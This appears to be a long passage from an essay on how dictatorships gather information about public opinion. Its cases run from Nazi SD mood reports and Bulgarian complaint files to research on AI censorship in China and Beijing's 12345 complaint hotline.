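Testifying at Nuremberg on 3 January 1946, Ohlendorf called his service "the only authority offering criticism within the Reich". In a May 1945 memorandum to the short-lived government that followed Hitler, he wrote that he had wanted an organ that would replace public criticism and let the leadership learn what people thought.

Ohlendorf had strong reasons to describe his work this way. In 1941 and 1942 he had commanded Einsatzgruppe D, one of the SS killing units in the Soviet Union, and The National WWII Museum's *Otto Ohlendorf, Einsatzgruppe D, and the 'Holocaust by Bullets'* holds him responsible for the murder of 90,000 Jews, Roma and Communists. At the trial where he was sentenced to death in 1948, his lawyers credited the SD's reports with many improvements, such as keeping the universities open and stopping attacks on schoolteachers, according to the record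 of the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. They also quoted an Allied intelligence handbook, reproduced in the same record, that called the reports "extremely frank". The handbook is better evidence than the lawyers' list, because Allied officers had no obvious reason to flatter the SD. But it supports only the claim that the reports were candid, not that they changed policy.

*Die „Wandlungen unseres Kampfes“* notes that Ohlendorf had told his staff much the same during the war, so he did not invent his argument for the court. But it warns historians against accepting his picture of the SD as a neutral polling institute. In 1942, for example, the SD, which thought the courts were not harsh enough, gave the justice minister a list of 72 judgments it disagreed with. In 43 of these cases, he responded by handing over people whose sentences were considered too mild to the Gestapo, the secret police,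 for imprisonment in concentration camps.

Kröll lists propaganda offices, party branches, senior judges and regional governors who, like the SD, reported on the public mood. The SD was interested only in the mood of people the regime counted as part of the nation. In 1941 one of its offices reported that newsreel scenes of Jews assembled for forced labour had amused cinema audiences, but it did not ask what the Jews in those scenes thought.

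### What the SD heard in November 1943

Within those limits, the SD could learn a good deal. On 29 November 1943 it sent the party's head office a long report on public trust, available in English as *SD Report to the Party Chancellery* (1943) in German History in Documents and Images. The SD wrote that people no longer trusted the press and radio because broadcasters had presented retreats as successes. It reported that people were reading between the lines and increasingly turning to news from neutral and enemy countries.

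People also resented unequal sacrifice. They had noticed leading figures buying farmland, enlarging their villas despite the shortage of building materials, and acquiring private air-raid shelters. They said the leaders "preach water but drink wine". Some workers had begun to talk again of classes that exploited them. The SD concluded that trust would depend on sharing the burdens of the war fairly.

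This includes reasons, a claim of injustice and, by implication, a remedy, which is far more than a mood score would provide. Secret monitoring can evidently pick up all three if people still talk to one another and someone records what they say. The claim of injustice was hardly new, but it had reached the party's head office without a petition or a demonstration.

The least convincing passage concerns Hitler, in whom the SD found faith "virtually unshaken". Kröll points out that the reports had long treated him as beyond criticism, which the historian Marlis Steinert called the opinion researchers' kowtow. The Leipzig office made an exception on 5 February 1943, just after the German defeat at Stalingrad, when it reported that educated people there had largely or wholly lost confidence in him. That confidence may have recovered by November, as the SD believed. But people who doubted Hitler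 had good reason to keep quiet, and SD officers who heard them had good reason not to write it down, so readers in Berlin could not tell how much doubt had gone unspoken or unrecorded.

Kröll also finds that the reports were generally slightly too favourable, and that their writers tended to blame criticism of the regime on small groups, such as strict Catholics or intellectuals. Censorship also affected the conversations being reported. Without reliable news, people swung between extreme optimism and despair and believed wild rumours. When propagandists described food shortages in Britain, listeners concluded that German rations were about to fall. Even an honest informant would therefore have recorded opinions that people had formed from guesswork and could not test in open argument.

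### How leaders took bad news

The Nazi leadership did sometimes act on the reports. Kröll describes propaganda officials countering rumours and occasionally getting a shortage relieved. In 1942, after several reports of complaints that black marketeers and people with connections were escaping punishment, Hitler responded by attacking the judiciary in a speech. The courts became more severe, although the complaints had been about unequal treatment.

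As the war went badly, almost all the news was bad, and reporting it accurately became dangerous for the SD. Martin Bormann, who ran the party's head office, distinguished people's passing mood from their underlying attitude, which he declared faultless. The SD told its branches to assume the same until they had proof otherwise. This distinction let SD officers keep reporting gloomy moods without being accused of defeatism, but it also gave leaders an excuse to ignore any gloomy report.

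Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, read the reports closely but chose what suited him. In January 1943 he wrote in his diary that they showed the people wanted total war as soon as possible. By April he was calling the reports defeatist. On 6 May the SD described the public as calm but lacking the necessary belief in final victory (quoted in Peukert, 1989). On 21 May the series received a duller title, "SD Reports on Domestic Questions", and its printed copies became state secrets.

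According to *Die „Wandlungen unseres Kampfes“*, Goebbels never wanted the reporting to stop, because he found it too useful. He persuaded Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to restrict the reports to himself and the innermost leadership. He thought most other readers lacked the political judgement to handle them. Critics of the reports complained that writing down rumours and jokes helped to spread them.

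Historians disagree about whether the reporting stopped in mid-1944. Kröll says the leadership ended it then because of the criticism in it. But *Die „Wandlungen unseres Kampfes“* cites mood reports from as late as April 1945 and argues that the SD's work with the propaganda ministry intensified until the end. The regular series may have stopped while other reporting continued.

Ohlendorf himself limited what his staff could report. In the summer of 1944 he told his regional chiefs not to write about the private lives of party leaders, such as their drinking and hunting, although people had been complaining about such behaviour. The SD did not lift the restriction until March 1945, when Bormann wanted the names of party officials who fled from the enemy. On 28 March, less than six weeks before Germany surrendered, the SD officer Wilhelm Spengler wrote a special report for Goebbels on the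 collapse of trust. He protected himself by stringing together quotations from the public, and waited until the end to write in his own words that people's doubts now extended to Hitler.

Even if software read everyone's messages, the officials who chose its categories and summarised its results for Bormann might well still be afraid of him.

### Letters and informants in Bulgaria

Communist governments also spied on the public, but they encouraged people to complain too. The political scientist Martin Dimitrov has studied how governments used spying and complaints together, especially in Bulgaria, where Todor Zhivkov ruled for 35 years. According to the abstract of *What the Party Wanted to Know* (Dimitrov, 2014), much of his evidence comes from about 2,000 files of a Communist Party research centre, found in a closet during repairs to the state archive in Sofia.

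Political scientists use the term "dictator's dilemma" for a problem that repression creates: people are too frightened to show their discontent, so a dictator cannot tell how much there is, and more repression makes them hide it better. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), Dimitrov argued that communist governments could largely avoid this problem by combining information that citizens volunteered with information the state extracted from them.

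| | Complaints that citizens volunteer | Information that the state extracts |
|---|---|---|
| How the state gets it | Letters and visits to officials | Informants and other surveillance |
| What it is good for | Finding failures of policy, corrupt officials and changes in trust | Finding opponents and hearing what people won't write to an official |
| Why it may mislead | Political subjects are dangerous to raise | People who suspect that someone is watching may feign support |

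Dimitrov considers complaints the more reliable of the two. He says people who ask for a flat or an unpaid pension do not lie about being dissatisfied, so their letters are free of preference falsification. They may still exaggerate, since a family that wants a new flat has a reason to describe the old one as uninhabitable. But this exaggeration makes conditions look worse than they are, while the flattery a dictator usually hears makes them look better, and an official can check the claim by visiting the flat.

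Information that states extracted from citizens was harder to use than information citizens volunteered. Dimitrov lists 14 ways communist states assessed discontent, including monitoring jokes and, in one Bulgarian report, dreams. Officials never relied much on the jokes because they could not tell whether a person who told one was dangerous or just enjoyed it.

The quality of informants may also have changed. Dimitrov told a seminar, summarised in the Wilson Center's *Ensuring Compliance*, that until the 1960s the Bulgarian secret police recruited people with both rewards and punishments. From the 1970s, international pressure over human rights limited the punishments, so most informants were volunteers who wanted something in return. These volunteers were probably more willing than coerced informants, but they had a motive to make their reports sound important.

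### When complaints fall

Dimitrov found in the archives that complaints fell as the Eastern European regimes approached collapse, though he had expected them to rise. Officials at the time interpreted the decline as a loss of trust. People write to an office if they think it might help them, and when they give up on it, they stop writing and become more likely to protest.

Complaints can fall while problems grow if fewer people expect an answer. Suppose that 10,000 households in a city have serious faults in their flats, and 30 per cent of them write to the council, which receives 3,000 letters. Some years later, 15,000 households have serious faults, but only 15 per cent still expect an answer and write. The council now receives 2,250 letters, a quarter fewer than before, although the number of households with serious faults has grown by half.

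An official who knew only that fewer letters were arriving might think that conditions had improved. He would need an independent measure, such as an inspection of randomly chosen flats, to check. Greater fear of retaliation could also have reduced the number of letters, but Dimitrov says that fear in Bulgaria had fallen very low by the 1980s, so lost trust is the more plausible explanation there.

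A fall in complaints is therefore informative, but only to a government that had invited complaints in the first place. The Nazi leadership had no comparable series of letters to check against the SD's reports. Even a government that invites complaints eventually loses this source of information if officials ignore the letters they receive.

Neither complaints nor informants gave the Bulgarian state good information about its ethnic and religious minorities, who made up about a tenth of the population. Members of these minorities rarely complained, and the state could not recruit enough informants among them. The government turned to repression and forced assimilation. Matovski (2024), in *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, a review of Dimitrov's book, adds that minorities were always the first to rebel.

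### What the Stasi knew

The Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, wrote secret reports for the country's leaders for 36 years, starting after the uprising of June 1953. Münkel's *Die DDR im Blick der Stasi* explains that they covered real and supposed opposition, economic problems, shortages, the public mood, and how many people were leaving or escaping. *Bevölkerungsstimmungen in der geschlossenen Gesellschaft*, a study of the mood reports from the 1960s and 1970s, examines their role and limits as a "substitute for a public sphere".

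The Stasi could sometimes warn of trouble. On 17 March 1970, two days before the West German chancellor Willy Brandt visited Erfurt, it told the leadership that people had high hopes for the meeting and that there might be unrest if it disappointed them, according to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek.

In 1989 the Stasi reported to the ruling party that even supporters of the regime were now criticising the leadership. According to Stasi-Mediathek, the most loyal officials could see why so many people were leaving the country. This mattered because a government can dismiss criticism from known opponents much more easily than criticism from its own members. But protests had already spread across the country when the Stasi wrote the report. The report shows that the leaders heard how far their support had eroded, but not that they learned it from secret monitoring before they learned it from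 the marchers in Leipzig and elsewhere.

### Not knowing and not acting

Dimitrov makes the stronger claim that governments across Eastern Europe knew how fast they were losing popularity and that 1989 was "a story about incapacity to act" on what they knew. Bulgaria had once used its information to give people what they most wanted and to punish only the most dangerous opponents. By the late 1980s, its economy was too weak to pay for concessions, and people were no longer frightened enough for selective repression to work.

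Matovski's review supports this. Zhivkov was well informed about public discontent and even knew that members of the Politburo, the party's top committee, were plotting to remove him, but he couldn't stop them. Erich Honecker in East Germany also lost power despite having a highly capable surveillance system.

There is good evidence that these rulers knew people were unhappy, but the evidence is weaker on whether they could have predicted a revolution. As with Lohmann's ten potential rebels, the same grievances can lead to revolt or to no revolt, and a file on each person's opinions would not be enough to predict which would happen.

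Secret opinion reports also covered only part of what these governments needed to know. A Bulgarian minister could learn from letters that families were waiting for flats without learning how to make a planned economy build more of them. According to Matovski, the regimes' main weakness was their inability to govern advanced industrial societies. That may have been partly due to a lack of information about costs and production, which neither complaints nor informants were likely to provide.

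A regime's survival is a poor test of how well informed it was. At the same seminar as Dimitrov, the historian Joseph Sassoon said that Iraq's Ba'th Party held power for 35 years partly by keeping people afraid, and that it used torture to extract information. Zhivkov ruled Bulgaria for just as long, although repression there declined over time and the government invited complaints.

Nazi Germany in 1943 failed differently from Bulgaria. Its leaders knew that people resented their villas and private shelters, and they could have given up some of these privileges without any economic growth. A year later the SD reported from East Prussia that party staffs were getting drunk on stored champagne and schnapps as the Red Army advanced. During the Great Leap Forward, by contrast, Beijing acted on false harvest figures, so better information might have saved lives if Mao had believed it.

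These cases suggest that secret reports can give a ruler much of the information he would get from open criticism. They are much worse at making him respond, because only he and a few colleagues know what is in them. If a newspaper had printed the story of the villas, their owners would have known that everyone else had read it too. Goebbels was able to keep the SD's findings to himself, and he had some reason to fear a wider readership. In Bulgaria, according to Matovski, the men who overthrew Zhivkov found the courage after reading the security service's reports on how unpopular the government had become.

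## What happens to the data when people know they are watched?

The SD heard some of what people said on trams and in shops because the speakers didn't know who was listening. Cameras throughout a city and software that reads everybody's messages are much harder to hide. People who know about them can choose their words and change their habits, and then the data show only how people behave when they know the authorities are watching.

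### Why discontent can look low

A few months before the Berlin Wall fell, Kuran (1989) argued in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who come to dislike their government usually hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. People are more likely to speak up when many others already have, since a lone critic is easier to punish than one of thousands.

Suppose a bus company imposes a new timetable on ten drivers, and nine of them hate it. Each will tell the manager only after a certain number of colleagues have done so.

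| Driver | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues who must speak first | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Never |

A complains at once, but B and C will each complain only after two others have, so nobody follows. The manager hears one complaint and thinks the other nine drivers are content. Then B has a bad week and decides to complain after only one other driver has. B's complaint prompts C to complain, then D, and soon nine drivers are complaining, although B is only slightly less cautious than before and nobody's opinion of the timetable has changed.

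*Now out of Never*, Kuran's 1991 article, applies this reasoning to the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. By hiding their dislike of their governments, East Europeans misled everyone, including themselves, about whether an uprising could succeed. This is compatible with Dimitrov's finding that the governments knew how unpopular they were.

Kuran told Persuasion that if people's preferences were written on their foreheads, we would easily see that they were about to take to the streets. That seems slightly too strong, because the bus manager would also need to know that B was now waiting for one colleague instead of two. People can also falsify their preferences in the other direction. Once nine drivers are complaining, J may join in to avoid an argument, so complaints made during a revolt may also be insincere.

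### Bad data and faster computers

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argues that dictators have trouble getting good information in the first place. It was a reply to Harari, who expected AI to turn the concentration of information into an advantage for them. The essay accepts that machine learning appeals strongly to such rulers, because it seems to show whether their subjects like what they are doing. But officials have a reason to doctor figures that affect their careers, as Chinese officials did with the harvest figures of 1958. Software trained on doctored figures will reproduce the errors.

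They also argue that some errors reinforce themselves. Suppose a program predicts unrest in a district because the police made many arrests there last year. The police send more officers, who make more arrests, and the next prediction is higher still. In a country with a free press, a reporter may point out that the district is no more rebellious than its neighbours. Farrell and his co-authors expect such loops to last longer where nobody can criticise them openly.

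Farrell later called these arguments "plausibility claims" in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023). He wrote the post because another political scientist, Eddie Yang, had since tested a similar idea.

### Yang's experiment

Yang started with 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese platform resembling Twitter. He had also obtained a model that a Chinese social media company used to score posts for political sensitivity, so he could approximate the methods of working censors. He then examined how accurately AI could do the censors' job in different conditions. According to Farrell's account and the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), he found that:

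- AI was less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression beforehand.
- The drop in accuracy was larger during crises, when people were more willing to say what they thought.
- Adding more of the same kind of data, even a great deal more, brought only negligible improvement.
- Adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, which the Chinese government doesn't censor, improved accuracy significantly.

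Yang presented the work in 2025 as *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, with the same main findings. The course reading list in Reilly (2026), *Democracy & Authoritarianism*, cites it as a 2026 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*.

His explanation is that frightened people avoid writing what the censor is looking for, so the software has few examples to learn from. More cautious posts don't supply the missing examples, but the Twitter posts do, so countries with free speech inadvertently help to train the censors of countries without it. Nathan Law (2026), a Hong Kong activist, points out in *China’s AI-Empowered Censorship* that this help is limited because the puns and coded phrases people use on Weibo may not resemble anything on Western platforms. He advises Chinese critics abroad to write plainly, so that the censors can't learn the code from them.

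Yang measured how well AI can censor posts, which is a different task from finding out what people think. A censor's software fails if it doesn't recognise a forbidden opinion when somebody posts one. Better training examples can fix this, as the Twitter posts did. But when a government is trying to measure opinion, an unhappy person may also post nothing, or post something cheerful. The government can't learn from foreign examples how many such people there are.

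The experiment is direct evidence about censorship but only indirect evidence about measuring opinion. It suggests that repression removes a good deal of dissent from what people write. But part of the gap may come from deletion, and a government can keep copies of the posts it deletes, so it loses only what people never wrote.

The result for crises is also less clear for opinion than for censorship. Software trained on cautious posts will perform worst when people suddenly start to speak openly, which is when a nervous government most needs it. But an official who read the posts directly might learn more from a week of open posts than from the whole previous year.

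People also learn from censorship what to avoid. In September 2025, microphones picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin talking about organ transplants and living to 150. Law recounts that a user of the messaging app WeChat then sent a colleague a joke about immortality, but it never arrived. Another user tested the phrase and got the same result. Anyone who tests a phrase this way learns to use a different one. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022), a survey of 526 Weibo users, documents both self-censorship and various ways of getting round the censors.

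Recent language models have learned from text written in many countries, so they should recognise dissent that a model trained only on Weibo would miss. But that text includes a great deal of propaganda. Yang (2024), in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, notes that Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia backed by the Chinese government, has over 27 million entries, while the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks, has 1.3 million. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, found that software trained on Baidu Baike associated words such as "democracy" with quite different adjectives than software trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia did.

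Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Nature* that state-coordinated media can affect AI systems the state doesn't regulate. In one test, they gave 6,051 prompts about 37 countries to models including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet (Fortune, 2026). The models tended to describe countries with less press freedom more favourably in those countries' main languages than in English. A ruler who asks such a model in his own language how his country is doing may therefore get an answer shaped partly by his own propaganda.

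### Finding opponents and measuring opinion

Many governments also want software to pick out individual opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that this creates a "calibration dilemma". The software gives each person a risk score, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as dangerous. A low cut-off catches opponents whom a higher one would miss, but it also catches more innocent people, who may turn against the government as a result.

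The dilemma is severe because active opponents are rare. If 100 people in a population of a million are opponents, software that correctly classifies 99 per cent of opponents and 99 per cent of everyone else will flag 99 opponents and 9,999 other people (1 per cent of the remaining 999,900). The middle row of the table shows this case. The other two rows use invented error rates to show what a stricter or looser cut-off might do.

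| Cut-off | Opponents caught | Opponents missed | Innocent people flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 70 | 30 | About 1,000 | 6.5% |
| Middle (99% accurate for both groups) | 99 | 1 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Loose (catches everyone, wrongly flags 5%) | 100 | 0 | 49,995 | 0.2% |

Anastasopoulos and Lian describe governments alternating between the two errors, tightening controls before a sensitive date and loosening them after a backlash. They also warn that local officials may hide alerts when their superiors want stability and exaggerate them when their superiors want vigilance. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anyone who later used those codes to study the spread of infection would have wrongly counted these depositors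 as health risks.

But they go too far in concluding that a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach". In the middle row, the police have reduced a million suspects to about 10,000 and lost only one opponent. If they ran a second check, equally accurate and with unrelated errors, about 98 opponents and 100 innocent people would remain. But a second program reading the same evasive messages would probably make many of the same mistakes. Human investigators might not, but 10,000 investigations are expensive. A system can also be useful to the police without being very accurate. Cao, Li and Yue (2025), in *AI-tocracy*, found that a Chinese automated censorship system's decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and that its main strength was profiling users on a large scale.

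The difficulty of identifying rare opponents has little effect on a government's ability to measure general discontent. If 40 per cent of the million dislike a new tax, and the same software correctly classifies 99 per cent of people on each side, the estimate will be 40.2 per cent. That is close enough for practical purposes, even though the software misclassifies 10,000 people.

Preference falsification distorts the average much more. If half of those who dislike the tax pretend to like it, the software will report 20.6 per cent. The government can't correct this without knowing how many people are pretending, and that number will change with every arrest people hear about.

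### Under a benign ruler

A governing AI that punished nobody for their opinions would remove the strongest reason for hiding them, but only if people believed that it wouldn't punish them and that the next government couldn't use the same records. They might still hide some opinions from their neighbours or employers. A nurse who thinks her hospital is dangerous may trust the government completely and still not want her manager to see what she has written.

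Some evidence from democracies suggests that surveillance changes behaviour even where people have little reason to expect punishment. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing Edward Snowden's revelations about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects connected with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs, then fell by about 20 per cent, while articles on less sensitive subjects showed no comparable drop. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people also made fewer Google searches for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

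Other research found smaller changes in behaviour. Sören Preibusch, in *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), concluded that people's use of privacy tools had hardly changed, despite continuing news coverage. A 20 per cent drop on a few sensitive subjects would also have little effect on most of what a government wants to measure. For example, people are unlikely to stop taking the bus just because the council counts passengers.

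Penney's result is still a problem for passive sensing, because reading an encyclopedia article is a behavioural trace. The argument for using traces was that people leave them without thinking about an audience. His readers apparently did think about one, and some left no trace because they avoided the articles.

A benign ruler may even give people new reasons to alter their data. If the government uses data to decide who gets help, people can gain by appearing to need it. Anastasopoulos and Lian cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

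Colombia used a poverty score based on household surveys to decide who qualified for benefits. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), the economists Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found that after local officials learned the formula, suspiciously many households scored just low enough to qualify. People can game phone records as well as surveys. If people in Togo learned that cash aid went to those who made few calls, some would make fewer calls or buy a second SIM card to hide some of them. The government would then pay some of the wrong people, and its map of poverty would become less accurate each year it used the method.

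Keeping the formula secret would slow this down, but it would also prevent people from finding mistakes in it. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight instead estimated how hard each kind of phone behaviour is to fake and gave less weight to the easy ones. In a field experiment in Kenya, this worked better than a standard model when people knew the rule. Careful design of this kind can reduce the incentive to cheat, but it doesn't remove it.

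### Opinions that nobody holds

People can invent opinions as well as hide them. In 2017 the US communications regulator asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million, and New York's attorney general reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had funded a campaign that submitted about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal, many of them using real people's names without permission. A 19-year-old student had submitted more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

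These comments were addressed to an official body, so fabrication corrupts articulated voice at least as badly as it corrupts sentiment analysis. It ruins the count first, so a regulator could learn almost nothing from the 22 million comments about how many Americans supported repeal. But a lawyer's argument that the repeal would break a particular statute is just as sound or unsound no matter who submits it. First-hand reports are harder to use because someone has to verify them. A claim that a provider has been blocking a rural clinic's calls, for example, is useful only if the clinic exists, and someone has to call it to check.

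Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that one person could soon use language models to run thousands of personas, each with its own history and way of writing. Older bots tended to repeat the same script, so platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. The new personas could avoid detection by varying their slang and when they post. They could also test which messages get the best response.

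Schroeder and colleagues describe an imminent danger, though they note that 1 per cent of Twitter users saw 70 per cent of what a Russian operation posted there in 2016, with no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. That finding gives some reassurance about persuasion, but a persona can mislead a government that monitors posts without persuading anyone, because the software only has to count it as a resident.

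Sentiment on local questions is the easiest to distort because few people post about them. Suppose residents have written 1,000 posts about a minibus plan, half of them hostile. A bus company that wants the contract could write 200 fake posts supporting the plan in an afternoon, reducing the hostile share to about 42 per cent.

Real people also suffer when officials start looking for fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms and other users to mistake some genuine users for bots. A government that dislikes what it reads will find it convenient to blame bots.

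Asking people directly doesn't avoid the problem if the survey is online. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI persona that answers online surveys, and reported in 2025 that it passed 99.8 per cent of the checks meant to catch inattentive or automated respondents. He calculated that adding 10 to 52 such responses to each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election would have changed which candidate was ahead.

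Physical traces are generally harder to fake than words. Faking 10,000 bus journeys means paying 10,000 fares, and faking a crowd in a square means gathering real people. Phone data are easier to fake. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart containing 99 phones through Berlin, and Google Maps showed a traffic jam.

A government could require commenters to prove their identity, which would have stopped the student who used invented names. It would also stop the tenant who is afraid of her landlord, if she thinks he might see her comment. Cryptographers have designed credentials that prove someone is a real resident without revealing which one. These credentials could solve much of the problem, provided the tenant believes they work.

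## Why does China's government still ask for complaints?

A Beijing tenant in a dispute with her landlord can phone 12345, the city's public service hotline. The hotline took 25.8 million requests in 2025, more than one per resident. Beijing also has street cameras, censors who read social media, and police who can follow people's movements and messages. The city has expanded the hotline since 2019, even though China's government is probably better placed than any other to stop asking for complaints and rely on surveillance. Much of what Chinese officials monitor online also consists of complaints.

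### What the censors leave online

Chinese censors delete many posts but leave much of the criticism of the government. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could delete them, then checked which ones had disappeared. Censors were not much more likely to delete harsh criticism of the government than other posts. They concentrated on posts that might lead people to gather in the street, even if those posts supported the government.

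The government probably tolerates this criticism partly because it is useful to read. Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) studied 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 and found millions about protests and strikes, which helped predict particular events. They also found that posts naming an official and mentioning corruption predicted later charges against that official (recounted in Pan and Chen, *Concealing Corruption*, 2018). This doesn't prove that the posts led to the charges, because some users may have heard about an investigation that had already begun.

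Reading the posts need not take much labor. Qin and his co-authors estimated that finding three years of strikes among Weibo posts would take 2,080 hours, or one person working full-time for a year. A language model could now do most of that work in far less time. But both studies describe the internet of the early 2010s, and people who have since become more careful may reveal less.

### What one prefecture kept to itself

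Reading posts is useful to the leadership only if the reader passes on what they contain. In China, the Communist Party's propaganda departments do much of this work at every level from the centre down to the county. Each department monitors opinion in its own area and reports to the one above it. However, the local leaders people complain about also decide whether the propaganda officials get promoted.

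In December 2014 somebody leaked the emails of the propaganda department in what Pan and Chen call J. Prefecture, in south central China. (A prefecture ranks between a province and a county.) The archive contained 643 reports on online opinion. The department had sent some to the province and kept others for use within the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what it had noticed with what it had passed on. They focused on 1,412 complaints from January to November 2014.

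| Whom the complaint accused | Complaints | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prefecture's own officials or agencies | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Counties where at least two prefecture leaders had been born or had worked | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| All complaints, including those that accused no official | 1,412 | 590 | 42% |

Provincial officials heard, for example, that a police chief in one county had led officers in torturing people to make them confess, but not that about ten municipal officers in another county had beaten citizens outside a building where officials were holding a conference on petitions and social stability.

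Pan and Chen adjusted for other differences between the complaints, such as tone and whether they came from personal experience. A complaint accusing the prefecture was still 21 percentage points less likely to be reported to the province. The gap between favoured and other counties was 11 points, but this was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The department also held back problems that affected many people more often than those that affected one household, and it was much more likely to forward mild complaints than angry ones. A provincial official who read only these reports would have thought that J. Prefecture's problems affected fewer people and caused less anger than they did.

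The reports also included an overall rating of public mood, which was almost always positive. Only 20 reports had a negative rating, and all of these were softened with a phrase such as "tending toward the negative". Officials who wanted to know what was wrong would have learned much more from the individual complaints than from this rating.

The department had little need to delete anything. About 84 per cent of the complaints were on websites that the prefecture couldn't censor. The province could have found them with a search engine, and Pan and Chen infer that it wasn't looking. The province may also have learned of some cases through phone calls or meetings, which the emails don't show, or it may have preferred not to know. The evidence comes from one prefecture, although leaders had similar career incentives in 45 of the 54 others that Pan and Chen sampled.

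These findings favour automation in one respect, because an AI in the provincial capital could read every public post without relying on propaganda officials, who can withhold posts about their friends. Central authorities were building a system to gather complaints from social media, though Pan and Chen's interviews indicated that it would reach only as far down as prefectures. But even if an AI replaced the officials who pass complaints on, it would still depend on residents choosing to write them.

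### From phone call to league table

A hotline can bypass the same officials. Beijing's system, called "swift response to public complaints", began in 2019 and works like this:

1. A resident phones or writes to 12345. Operators answer simple questions on the spot.
2. If someone has to act, the operator writes a work order and sends it to the office responsible. This may be a district department, a neighbourhood office, a city department or a state-owned company.
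3. The office has a deadline, from two hours for emergencies to 15 days for difficult problems.
4. The hotline calls the resident back to ask whether the office got in touch, whether it solved the problem and whether the resident is satisfied.
5. The city turns the answers into rates of response, resolution and satisfaction, which the Beijing Municipal Government's *Swift Response to Public Complaints* (2026) lists as its measures of performance. City leaders use them to rank districts and neighbourhood offices every month.

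The fourth step matters most for information. A neighbourhood office can't hide a complaint, because the city received it first, and the office can't just declare the problem solved, because the city asks the resident.

The figures for 2025 come from the hotline's annual report, the Beijing Administration of Government Services and Data Management's *北京 12345 市民服务热线 2025 年度数据分析报告* (2026). Requests rose by 6.6 per cent, and 89 per cent came by phone. Operators answered 64 per cent directly and sent the other 9.4 million to an office. The resolution rate was 97.3 per cent and the satisfaction rate 97.7 per cent. If the resolution rate applies to the requests sent to an office, about 250,000 of them remained unresolved.

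Many of these requests have little to do with how well the government performs. About 7.1 million concerned online platforms. People wanted refunds for concert tickets, restaurants disputed their contracts with delivery companies, and couriers objected to how those companies managed them. Requests about platforms rose by 1.61 million in a year. The state broadcaster CGTN (2026) puts the total for 2024 at 24.195 million, so platforms account for the entire net increase. An official who read the rising total as growing anger with the city would therefore have been wrong.

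The details of complaints are more useful than the total number. Complaints about urban rail peaked in May, when stricter security checks began. Ticket-gate data might have shown passengers arriving later or staying away, but callers could say that the checks were the reason. The city also selects the most frequent and difficult problems for special attention. In 2025 it selected 13, including social insurance for platform workers and water supply in villages.

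The satisfaction rate is harder to trust. *Technology-enabled hotline raises citizens' sense of happiness* (Wang, 2024) quotes an official who said the resolution rate was only 53 per cent when the reform began. Offices may well have become better at fixing problems. But an official whose rank depends on a call-back also has a reason to plead with residents for a good answer, or to spend his time on the easiest problems.

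Zhang Xiaojin, who directs an institute for digital government at Tsinghua University, raised similar concerns in an interview with Zheng (2026). He said that satisfaction with hotlines looks high across the country, partly because simple enquiries are easy to satisfy, and that cities differ much more in how they handle old disputes or problems involving several departments. He wanted cities to stop inflating their figures, and warned against hotlines that produce good numbers while exhausting their staff. The hotline solves much of the problem that Pan and Chen found, because the city receives the complaint itself, but it gives local officials a new figure that they have reason to make look good.

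### Language models on the line

Chinese cities have begun to use language models at nearly every step of this process. By 2024, Beijing's system was drafting work orders and suggesting answers to operators, and that year the hotline also tried out a robot for the call-backs (Beijing Municipal Government, 2024). In February 2025, the hotline in Liaoning province added a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to analyse and answer requests (Global Times, *Chinese localities adopt DeepSeek as application of AI accelerates in China*, 2025).

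Luoyang, a city in Henan, trained several models on millions of old work orders to interpret complaints and choose which office should handle each one. In June 2026 a local official told China City News that the models' combined accuracy in routing complaints and suggesting replies had passed 80 per cent, based on staff checks. As many as one complaint in five may therefore start in the wrong office. This is a nuisance if the office forwards the complaint, but a complaint that fits no office's duties could circulate for a long time.

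Shanghai has gone furthest towards the idea of a government that needs no complaints. In *采购需求*, a 2026 tender for its hotline, the Shanghai Municipal Government seeks models that detect risks early and help the city act before people complain instead of responding afterwards. This aim resembles the Garden scenario from Demos Helsinki, in which officials learn what residents need from their behaviour. But the contract is largely for analysing the hotline's own records. The models would be trained on past complaints to predict where new ones are likely to arise, much as the poverty model in Togo was trained on survey answers.

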